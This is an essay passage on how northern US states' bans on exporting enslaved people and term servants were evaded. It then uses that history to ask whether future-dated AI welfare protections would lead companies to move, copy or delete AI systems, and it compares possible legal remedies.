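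Searching for the missing people in person was no easier. In 1828 *Freedom's Journal*, a black newspaper in New York City, reported that a high constable named Garragues had spent three months looking for stolen children in Louisiana and Mississippi. He came back with two boys, seventeen-year-old Ephraim Lawrence and fifteen-year-old Dailley, who was so ill from cruel treatment that nobody expected him to recover. Both were ready to testify against Henry Carr, who was accused of kidnapping them, but Carr died in prison before his trial.

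## What the export bans had in common and where they failed

Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York and New Jersey, the five states that ended slavery gradually, all restricted sales or removals to other states. Delaware, which kept slavery, also had an export ban. The laws combined consent requirements, fines and grants of freedom in different ways. Under all of them, a state could punish a seller who stayed but had no power over a buyer who had already taken the person away.

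### Rhode Island and the sale of Abigail

Rhode Island's legislature passed its ban in October 1779, five years before its gradual emancipation law, in response to a single sale. *Rhode Island Acts to Prevent an Enslaved Family from Being Transported* (McBurney, 2022) describes how John Rice paid Carder Hazard, a farmer and county judge, $3,000 that May for a woman named Abigail and three of her daughters, the eldest aged seven. Rice told people he came from Hartford, Connecticut, but his home was Hartford, North Carolina.

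Lodowick Stanton, whom Rice had hired to drive his wagon, helped Abigail and the girls hide. The legislature had the sheriff take charge of them and ordered Rice's agent to sell them to Rhode Islanders. Stanton bought Abigail and her youngest daughter, and a militia colonel bought the other two. Both men signed bonds, with a penalty of $10,000, not to send them out of the state. The family avoided being taken to North Carolina, but they were still enslaved and lived on two different farms.

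The new act barred outsiders from buying enslaved people and carrying them off without their consent. Legislators justified it by the cruelty of taking people far from their "Friends and Acquaintance". McBurney finds this notable because most historians had thought such laws were motivated by the harsher conditions of southern slavery. An enslaved person who proved to a justice of the peace that someone had attempted such a sale received a certificate of complete freedom. A convicted buyer paid a fine equal to the person's value, and the informer got half. Owners could still sell someone out of the state if a county court found that person "notoriously unfaithful and villainous".

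McBurney knows of no case in which a court freed or fined anyone under the act. Owners may have obeyed it, or nobody may have enforced it. In the only case found so far, an owner used the exception for bad conduct to sell a woman to a buyer in Connecticut.

### Connecticut and Isaac Hillard's lawsuits

Connecticut's gradual emancipation law of 1784 freed children born after 1 March of that year when they turned twenty-five, but did not restrict exports. *Abolition Without Deliverance* (Menschel 2001) traces how the legislature added restrictions in stages. In 1788 it set a fine of £100 for kidnapping, decoying or forcibly carrying off a term servant, and the next year it offered half of the fine to whoever sued. People enslaved for life had no such protection until 1792, when the legislature applied the same fine to anyone who took them out of the state for sale, or bought or sold them for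 export. It also voided promissory notes for these sales, so a seller who gave the buyer credit could not sue for the money.

Both acts let owners who were moving away take the people they held, and neither stopped owners from selling those people on arrival. In 1798 a minister named Thompson planned to move from North Canaan to Virginia and take James Mars, an eight-year-old term servant, and James's parents, as the law allowed. Thompson suggested that he would sell them there, and Mars later wrote that Thompson expected about $2,000. The family fled a few hours before the journey and hid with neighbors. Thompson eventually gave up, freed the parents and sold James to a Connecticut farmer.

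Other owners only pretended to move. In 1795 Isaac Hillard, a private citizen, sued a man named Nickols for taking two black children to Virginia. Nickols produced sworn statements that he had paid taxes in Virginia and was on the militia rolls there, and the jury acquitted him. The Superior Court ordered a new trial after seeing evidence that the statements were fraudulent and that he had gone to Virginia to trade "in land and negroes".

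Hillard sued at least five other people in 1796 and 1797, all from towns within fifteen miles of the New York border. Menschel infers that owners near the border were more tempted to sell and less afraid of being caught. That is plausible, but one man brought all these lawsuits, and he may simply have heard about the sales closest to him. One defendant, Stephen Betts, had allegedly sold or taken a woman named Tamer and a boy named Amos to New York, which did not yet have a gradual emancipation law. New York had banned the sale of newly imported slaves since 1785, so if Betts sold them there, they may have had a claim to freedom.

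Hillard's share of each fine was £50, but he petitioned the legislature at least four times for the state's half as well, citing the "extraordinary Cost Trouble and expence" of the suits. If even the most persistent private prosecutor found the reward too small, few others were likely to sue for it.

### Delaware's ban without emancipation

Delaware never passed a gradual emancipation law, but its General Assembly did pass an act to prevent the exportation of slaves. The Assembly later strengthened it with *An additional Supplementary Act to an act, intituled, An act to prevent*, which allowed the state to seize ships fitted out for the African trade. In the supplement's preamble, the Assembly called that trade inconsistent with the "spirit of general liberty" in the state's constitution.

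Delaware law set no date for anyone's freedom. The state's export ban could keep enslaved people near their families and away from the plantations of the Deep South, but those who stayed remained enslaved for life unless an owner freed them. An export ban in a northern state did more for term servants, because those who stayed would also become free when their terms ended.

### Comparing the terms

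The table gives the main terms of the five northern bans. New Jersey's entry is for 1818, when the state barred owners from selling enslaved people to nonresidents, even with the enslaved person's consent.

| State | What was forbidden | Who could still leave | Penalty | Was the removed person freed? | Who could bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island, 1779 | Sale to an outsider for removal | Anyone who consented, or whom a court found "villainous" | The person's value | Yes | The enslaved person or an informer |
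| Pennsylvania, 1788 | Removal to live elsewhere | Anyone who consented before two justices | £75 | No | Anyone |
| Connecticut, 1788 and 1792 | Abduction of term servants; export of slaves for sale | Anyone whose owner was moving away | £100 | No, but term servants' friends could sue for damages | Anyone |
| New York, 1801 and 1813 | Export of slaves and term servants | Slaves of owners moving away after ten years; some convicts | $250 | Yes | Anyone |
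| New Jersey, 1818 | Sale to outsiders; removal | Consenting adult slaves of owners moving away after five years; some convicts | $500 to $2,000, prison, or both | Yes | Public prosecutors |

Rhode Island's fine was the only one that rose automatically with the price of slaves. The court would probably have used local prices, though, which were well below what a planter farther south would pay.

Connecticut's exception for owners who moved was the easiest to abuse. New York and New Jersey let such owners take only people enslaved for life, so owners could not lawfully have taken James Mars or the two children in the Nickols case out of either state for good. Judges there also did not have to decide whether a man like Nickols really meant to settle in Virginia.

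Pennsylvania relied on consent, as New Jersey had until 1818, but anyone who refused still had to go home with the owner. After 1818, New Jersey continued to require the private examination, but only for adults whose owners had also met the five-year rule.

### Northern freedom dates in southern courts

Some southern judges considered northern law when people sued for their freedom, though no northern legislature could require them to apply it. A Maryland court freed two people whom a New Jersey man had sold. In *Spotts v. Gillaspie*, the Virginia judge looked to Pennsylvania's 1780 act to decide the claim of Susanna, who had been born a term servant. Kentucky's highest court accepted that New York's 1788 act could free a woman as soon as a dealer bought her.

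These cases show that crossing the border did not automatically cancel a right to freedom. But claimants in Maryland, Virginia and Kentucky, which all bordered free states, had a better chance of finding a northern witness or document than those in Louisiana, where most of the Van Wickle ring's victims went. Captain Lee's trial in New Orleans did not decide whether anyone aboard his ship was entitled to freedom. A notary there recorded the freedom date of Prince, the term servant from New York, but as part of a sale, not a court ruling.

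Gigantino could not establish what happened to Aaron and Theodore, the small boys who went to Georgia with their mother, Molly, and were supposed to serve there until they were twenty-five. Aaron was four, so he had twenty-one years to wait. By then his owner might have died or sold him, and his New Jersey certificate might have disappeared. To claim his freedom, he would also have needed to know when he was due to be freed.

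Laws that freed people who were sold illegally gave them a stronger claim than a distant freedom date did. Under New Jersey's 1818 act, a term servant became free when his owner sold him to someone who planned to take him out of the state. He could sue at once and argue that he was already free when he left New Jersey. The Kentucky judges accepted this kind of argument under New York law. Pennsylvania's 1788 amendment gave no such claim to a term servant taken out of the state, so he could rely only on his original freedom date.

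The delay could also affect the next generation. In 1806 slaveholders in Bergen County, New Jersey, complained to the legislature that the children of female term servants would be free from birth, and Gigantino agrees that they were. A planter who treated a term servant as a slave for life would treat her children as slaves too. By the date she was due to be freed, she might have had several children whose freedom she also had to prove.

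### Senator Wilson's proposal

In 1818 James Wilson, a senator from New Jersey, sought federal support for the state bans by proposing that Congress forbid the transport of enslaved people between states wherever "the laws of such state" prohibited it. According to Gigantino, Wilson argued that traders had taken many people from New Jersey who were free, or soon would be, and condemned them to slavery for life. That summer a writer using the pseudonym "Humanity" had complained to Wilson in a published letter that the traders' "vast profits" let them hire the best lawyers in the state.

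Gigantino reports that southern members voted the proposal down because they did not want to lose a supply of workers or give the federal government more power over the domestic slave trade. But the index to the *Journal of the Senate of the United States of America* for the session that began that November lists a motion by Wilson "to regulate the transportation of slaves into the United States" and records that the Senate agreed to it. This may have been a different proposal, since "into the United States" suggests imports from abroad. If it was the same one, the Senate may only have agreed to send the question to a committee. Several other motions in the index went to committees that later dropped them.

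Wilson's proposal would have closed a gap in the law. Federal officials in New Orleans could charge Captain Lee with falsifying a manifest, but not with taking people out of New Jersey illegally. If Congress had made the removal a federal offense, officials might also have been able to prosecute Charles Morgan, who was safe from New Jersey's courts on his Louisiana plantation. But the case would probably still have gone to a local jury, and a New Orleans jury had already acquitted Lee. The proposal also depended on each state's rules, so it would not have stopped a Connecticut owner from moving to Virginia with his slaves and selling them there.

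### Bringing people back

Without federal help, northerners had to recover people one at a time. Sojourner Truth's son Peter came back from Alabama because the man who sent him there lived in New York and feared prosecution. In December 1818, a group of Virginians found several kidnapped black children from New York before they were sold. Gigantino writes that the children soon returned to their northern masters, although one was the son of a free woman.

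Finding people after a sale was much harder. *Freedom's Journal* reported in 1828 that the constable who searched Louisiana and Mississippi for three months brought back only James Dailley and Ephraim Lawrence. Gigantino describes Dailley both as a boy whose New Jersey owner had sold him and as a victim of the kidnapper Henry Carr, so it is unclear whether the original sale broke an export ban. At that rate, one searcher would have needed about seventeen years to bring back the at least 137 people the Van Wickle ring took, even if all of them had lived that long.

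People had the best chance of rescue before they left the North. Officials near Reading stopped Compton's and Raburgh's groups on the road, and the New York Manumission Society reached Jane Wilson before Raburgh could put her on a ship to Alabama. Both places had local abolitionists ready to help and a court willing to hear the case. Even so, Compton later recovered four people through New Jersey's courts.

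### Did the bans work?

One view is that the bans mostly worked once legislators tightened them. Jane Wilson's release supports this, because Mayor Colden freed her under New Jersey's 1818 act and could not have done so under the 1812 act. Gigantino also describes New Jersey's trade as slowing by December 1818. Dealers could no longer get certificates for new purchases, and ship captains risked prison for carrying people without a licence.

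The ban may have reduced the trade, but not by punishing many offenders. New Jersey juries acquitted Compton and two of his associates. The financial panic of 1819 may also explain the apparent decline, because cotton prices fell sharply and left planters with less money to spend just as the ban took effect. The decline may also be partly a gap in the records, since the new law ended most of the certificates on which historians rely and secret sales would have left far fewer traces.

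The other view, that the bans came after most of the harm, fits New Jersey well. From 1804 until 1812 its law on removals did not mention term servants, and for the next six years an owner could send them away with a certificate. Cotton planters were buying heavily in those years, and all three of the Van Wickle ring's ships sailed before the legislature acted. Pennsylvania also left a gap of eight years, and Connecticut one of up to eight, but both closed before the cotton gin of 1793 had raised southern demand.

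New York banned the export of term servants in 1801, when the oldest was not yet two, so delay does not explain why Peter still ended up in Alabama a quarter of a century later. Douma's estimate that New Yorkers sold at least 1,000 people south also suggests that an early ban was not enough, though some of those sales may have happened before 1801.

The census figures are inconclusive and show no clear drop in exports. After correction for the probable error in Washington County's 1810 count, the black population of New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and Connecticut grew almost as fast in the 1810s as in the 1820s.

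I think the late ban explains most of New Jersey's documented removals, and the tighter rules explain why Raburgh had such trouble completing his removals. The 1818 act probably ended the open trade, in which a judge could approve dozens of removals for his own relatives. It was less effective against people who worked in secret. In 1828 the Newark police arrested Andrew O'Conner on suspicion of kidnapping a term servant, then released him. They still believed that kidnappers had taken several freeborn children from the town, possibly to the South.

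## Would AI protections with a future start date move systems to laxer jurisdictions?

Northern owners knew years in advance what they would lose under gradual emancipation laws, and some moved enslaved people south before that happened. A law that protected AI systems starting on a future date could similarly tempt companies to move their systems to jurisdictions with laxer rules. This would matter for the systems' own sake only if some of them have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Researchers disagree about whether any AI system has interests now or ever will.

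This section compares slave owners with companies, not enslaved people with software, because nobody could reasonably doubt that enslaved people had interests. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls the analogy between emancipation and the recognition of machines "powerful but perilous" because it risks trivializing the achievements of the struggle for human rights.

Much of the disagreement is about consciousness. A team of neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers assessed existing systems against six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate, but thought future systems might qualify. Two philosophers argued that, if one of those theories is right, some AI agents may already be conscious. Rost describes both studies in *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) and cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25% to 30%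 for the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034. Rost calls such probabilities "not negligible", yet in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) he writes that they do not "demand precautionary governance".

### What the law protects now

No jurisdiction appears to protect AI systems for their own sake. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law treats them as objects wherever it has addressed the question. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* likewise says that state governance of AI systems that merit moral consideration for their own sake "does not yet exist". Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot named Sophia in 2017, but Chesterman regards that as a publicity stunt.

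Rost scored 31 jurisdictions on how well prepared they are for the possibility of AI sentience. The United Kingdom came first with 49 points out of 100, and no jurisdiction rated higher than "Partially Prepared". Language models produced the scores and people reviewed them, so small differences between countries mean little.

A legislature could protect AI systems without making them legal persons. Animals are objects in law too, as Alexander and colleagues point out, and many countries have animal welfare laws anyway.

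Several American states have instead passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", and applies the same rule to animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI. A Tennessee measure excluding AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's code became law in April 2026, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

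Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or leading a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill was still in committee in April 2026 (Ohio House, *House Bill 469*). In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a law confirming that AI cannot be a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

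State laws against AI personhood have little immediate effect because AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and describes their main effect as stopping judges from recognizing AI personhood on their own initiative. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organization, has challenged Utah's law in court.

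The closest thing to protection so far is a voluntary promise by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve its models' weights, the files that store a trained model, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers every model that Anthropic has released to the public, and future models that it uses significantly in-house. Anthropic can still take these models out of service. One reason for the promise, which Anthropic called the most speculative, was that models might have preferences or experiences that retirement affects. Anthropic also interviews models about their preferences when it retires them, but doesn't commit to acting on the answers.

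### The argument for expecting relocation

The argument that a delayed law would drive AI systems elsewhere has five premises:

1. A company that controls an AI system expects the law to cost it money from a known date.
2. The company can move the system before that date.
3. Another jurisdiction permits the use that the law will restrict.
4. The law's protection stops at the border.
5. The company gains more by moving than it loses in costs and penalties.

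If all five conditions are true, a company that cares only about money will move the system. Roughly the same conditions held for New Jersey owners of term servants in early 1818. For AI, the answer depends on what the law requires, how quickly models go out of date, and who buys their work.

### How much a company would lose

*Three kinds of digital minds governance*, an essay from the same blog as *Ten arguments*, distinguishes rules that prevent the creation of digital minds, rules that protect their basic interests, and rules that integrate them into society. The costs of complying with these rules differ greatly. A basic protection might forbid a company to destroy a system arbitrarily. The company would only have to store some files, which Anthropic describes as "small and low-cost", so it would be unlikely to build a data center abroad to avoid the rule.

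Rules that let AI systems own property or make contracts could cost a company far more, since it might have to share what the systems earn. Limits on how a company monitors or retrains its systems could also be expensive. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, warns that granting AI systems autonomy or avoiding intrusive oversight could make them harder to control. A government might therefore hesitate to pass the protections that would give companies the strongest reason to leave.

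The start date matters too, because models lose their commercial value quickly. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, less than two years after releasing it. If a model's earnings halve every year, a law that takes effect one year after the model's release affects half of its lifetime earnings. A law that takes effect after two years affects a quarter, and one that takes effect after five years affects only about 3%.

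A northern owner could get a high price in the South for a term servant near the freedom date, but an AI model near its protection date might be obsolete. If a legislature gave ten years' notice, as New York did in 1817, companies would have retired nearly all the models in use at the law's passage by the time the protections began. They would have no reason to smuggle these models out, but they would have time to decide where to build and run later ones.

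A company might also delete a model before the protections take effect. Whether this would harm the model depends on the same disputed question about interests, but the law would have hastened the arbitrary destruction it was meant to prevent. Anthropic currently retires models to make room for new releases, as its *Model deprecations* explains, and keeps the weights. It has promised not to delete the models covered by its commitment, but no law requires other companies to do the same.

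### Moving a copy

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are easy to move abroad. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second could send in about thirteen minutes.

A company could keep the original AI system at home, treat it as the law requires, and run a thousand unprotected copies elsewhere. A law modeled on the northern export bans might not cover this, because those bans dealt with "removal", and the original would still be in place.

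Copying would also make evasion harder to notice. Sojourner Truth knew her son was gone, but if a company copied a model to a laxer jurisdiction, the original would still be there and customers would see no change. The company's employees would be the most likely to know, so a law would need to protect those who reported it.

The company would still need somewhere to run the copies, and serving millions of users takes many advanced chips, data centers to house them and a lot of electricity. A company that already rented data centers in several countries could shift work between them, but one that had to build new capacity would need years and a lot of money. *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that firms will become more mobile as AI does more of their work, because this labor can "hop between datacentres". But it also lists the supply of computing power and the price of electricity among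 the factors that will decide where firms go.

National governments can write export controls that cover AI models' weights as well as chips. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that required a licence for many exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose weights had not been published. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule was not intended to protect AI systems for their own sake.

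Export controls apply at national borders, so they would not stop a company from moving its work from California to Utah. The northern states had the same problem and would have needed help from Congress to solve it.

### Where the old use would stay legal

If one country or state protected AI systems now, a company could move them almost anywhere else. Strict AI rules there would not necessarily prevent this, since existing rules protect people from AI and don't restrict how companies treat the systems. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have already ruled out AI personhood.

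Writers on legal personality disagree about whether differences between jurisdictions would last. Chesterman thinks that if one state gave AI systems some kind of legal personality, others would probably recognize it. Alexander and colleagues expect jurisdictions to handle the question differently, which would create conflicts of law.

Utah's statute supports the second view, because it forbids government bodies to "recognize" AI personhood as well as to grant it. A system with legal personality elsewhere would presumably have none in Utah. Idaho's statute only forbids granting it, so a lawyer there could argue that a court may still recognize personhood granted by another state. That argument might fail, but it is easier to make under Idaho's wording than Utah's.

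Recognition would also do little for a system whose protections did not depend on personhood. Courts do not apply one country's animal welfare law to a farm in another, and they would probably treat an AI welfare law the same way.

### Selling the work back

A planter who bought a New Jersey term servant wanted the labor in Louisiana, but an AI company could run its systems in one country and sell their work in another within seconds. The company could therefore move its systems out of a country that protected them and keep its customers there, unless that country regulated such sales.

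The European Union has tried to prevent similar avoidance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the EU's AI Act, quotes the drafters' statement that the act should cover providers in other countries if they intend their systems' output for use in the Union. The study also identifies a possible loophole. A company abroad could have a person make the final decision based on the system's output, then argue that what it sold in Europe came from a human.

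A rule like this would be harder to enforce if it were meant to protect the AI system. The AI Act is meant to protect people, and regulators can test a system's output for errors or bias. They could not tell from a translation or a piece of code how the company had treated the system that produced it. They would have to inspect a foreign data center or rely on the company's records. New Jersey's experience with Judge Van Wickle's certificates is a reason to be wary of records that no independent party has checked.

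Even so, a country with a large market has considerable power over companies that want to sell there. Suppose a company earns $200 million a year in profit from customers in the protecting country, and complying with the law would cost it $20 million a year. If it can serve those customers from abroad without complying, it saves money by moving as long as the move costs less than $20 million a year.

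Suppose the country shuts out any company it catches selling the work of unprotected systems. The company would risk $200 million to save $20 million, so evasion would pay only if the chance of detection were below 10%. In the earlier example of the owner's calculation, selling a term servant ten years before the freedom date paid if the chance of detection was below 49%. Northern states could fine a seller, but they had no market he needed that they could shut him out of.

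The outcome depends on the size of the market. If the company made only $10 million of its profit in the protecting state, it would do better to stop selling there than to spend $20 million on compliance.

### What companies and researchers predict

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that regulation will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, through "regulatory arbitrage". The paper disputes the underlying assumption that safety oversight is too costly. OpenAI's warning is weak evidence of what companies would do, because OpenAI would have to pay for compliance and so has a reason to argue for lighter rules.

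Corporate law provides some evidence that firms leave when leaving becomes easier. According to *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, Tesla and SpaceX moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas after a rule change let companies leave with the approval of a simple majority of shareholders. But a company can reincorporate without moving its factories or losing any customers, whereas moving the computing behind an AI service would require more than shareholder approval.

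Few writers on digital minds have discussed relocation. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* addresses it most directly. It warns that local rules against creating digital minds may simply lead developers to create them in other jurisdictions, and that rules protecting digital minds could have the same effect. It does not estimate how likely this is or consider whether a delayed start would make it more likely. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* makes the related point that competition between developers can be expected to erode costly protections over time.

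A company could also avoid a protective law without moving its systems. The law would have to define which systems it covered, probably by listing features that indicate consciousness or interests. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* warns that developers might hide these features, or remove them while keeping whatever makes the system matter morally. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) calls training a system to deny that it is sentient "AI silencing", and gives avoiding regulation as one possible motive. Retraining a model would often be cheaper than moving it, so a law that counted systems' statements about themselves as evidence would encourage companies to silence them. Van Wickle seems to have used a similar method when he overstated young people's ages to avoid the rules on minors.

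Some companies might not know that a future law would apply to them. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) warns that developers could create conscious systems by accident while trying to make them more capable. A company that did this unknowingly would have no reason to move its system until it learned that the law covered it.

### Landowners who cut their trees early

No country has adopted protections for AI systems that start at a future date, so nobody can measure how companies would respond. Economists have measured how landowners behave when they expect something on their land to become protected. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied forest owners in North Carolina, where the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker lives in old pine trees. The act makes it illegal to kill the birds or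 damage their habitat, so an owner whose land attracted woodpeckers could lose the right to cut the timber. Owners could avoid this by cutting the pines before they grew old enough to attract the birds.

Lueck and Michael used data on more than 1,000 forest plots from 1984 to 1990. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to harvest it, and the younger the trees were at harvest. Plots near woodpeckers could have differed from others in many ways, but the age of the trees is the more telling result because an owner who cuts trees young gives up growth that would have made them more valuable. Fear of the coming restriction is a good explanation for why owners accepted that loss.

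The landowners acted early in response to a growing risk that birds would arrive and trigger the restrictions, even though they had no announced date. This makes it more plausible that companies would act ahead of a law whose start date they knew. But the owners could not move their land, so they destroyed the habitat. The nearest equivalents for AI are deleting a model before the law applies to it, or designing one that lacks the protected features. The study therefore supports the idea that people act early to avoid protective rules, but does not show that they would choose relocation.

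### Comparing the remedies

A legislature that wanted to discourage relocation could change the timing of the law or what it covers, or seek help from other governments.

| Remedy | How it discourages relocation | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | Leaves no time to move between the law's passage and its start | Move while legislators are debating the bill |
| Rules tied to market access | Make foreign systems comply if companies sell their work in the protecting country | Use the systems in-house or sell elsewhere |
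| Protection that covers copies | Makes the company responsible for copies it runs abroad | Build a new system abroad from the start |
| Agreements between states | Leave fewer places with laxer rules | Move to a state that has not joined |

A law that took effect immediately would still give owners some warning. Several weeks before New Jersey's legislature voted on its ban in 1818, Lewis Compton obtained certificates for people he was taking out of the state. A legislature could reduce this advantage by covering every AI system that existed on the day the bill was introduced and cancelling any earlier permission to transfer one. But it would have to impose the full burden of protection at once, while scientists still disagreed about whether the systems had any interests to protect.

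As a compromise, a law could restrict transfers and deletion immediately but start the other protections later. New York did something like this in 1801, when it banned the export of term servants who were not yet two years old. Preserving weights is cheap, so the restriction on deletion would cost companies little if the systems turned out to have no interests. A transfer restriction would cost more because companies move models between data centers for ordinary business reasons, and the law would need to allow for that.

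A legislature could also tie the start of protection to scientific findings. In The Regulatory Review, Rost suggests a similar trigger for state laws against AI personhood, so that legislators would have to reconsider a ban if a body like the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. A trigger in a protective law would avoid setting a date before anyone knew whether protection was needed, but companies could follow the research and act early, as the North Carolina landowners did without a fixed date.

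Market access rules change the company's calculation the most, provided that the market is large. They would make it unprofitable for many companies to serve the protecting country from a laxer one, and the country could impose them without anyone else's agreement. Their main gap is that they don't cover work that never reaches a customer there. A company could run unprotected copies abroad to write its own software or do its own research, then sell only products that those copies had helped develop. Lawmakers would have to decide how far back in a product's history the rules should apply.

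A law that also protected copies of a model would close part of that gap. If it applied to the model's weights wherever they were, a company with staff and assets in the protecting state could not escape responsibility by running a copy elsewhere, just as Solomon Gedney could not ignore a New York court after sending Peter to Alabama. But a company that moved its whole business would be as hard to reach as Charles Morgan was in Louisiana. The law would also have little effect on models whose developers had already published the weights, since anyone anywhere could have downloaded them.

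*Ten arguments for digital minds governance* notes that digital minds would be cheap to copy but not necessarily cheap to protect. If every copy gained a separate right to continued operation, a company that ran a million copies for an afternoon might have to keep all of them running. A law could instead require the company to preserve one set of weights and to follow the law's rules on treatment for every running copy. That would work if the interests belonged to the model as a whole, but it would not protect a copy that had its own interest in continuing.

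Agreements between countries would do the most to prevent such moves, because a company cannot move to a laxer jurisdiction if none exists. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* lists international agreements on the treatment of digital minds among the possible conditions for ending a temporary ban on creating them. Rost reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on creating artificial consciousness until 2050. Both proposals would require cooperation between countries that are competing to develop AI.

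A treaty would not need to include every country at first. Companies that want to serve millions of people need large data centers, so a treaty among the states with most of the advanced chips could leave those companies few practical places to move their systems. But one member with enough computing power could undo much of the benefit by withdrawing, and might gain business by doing so. The members would also have to agree on which AI systems the treaty protected, which would be hard while scientists disagree about whether any are conscious.
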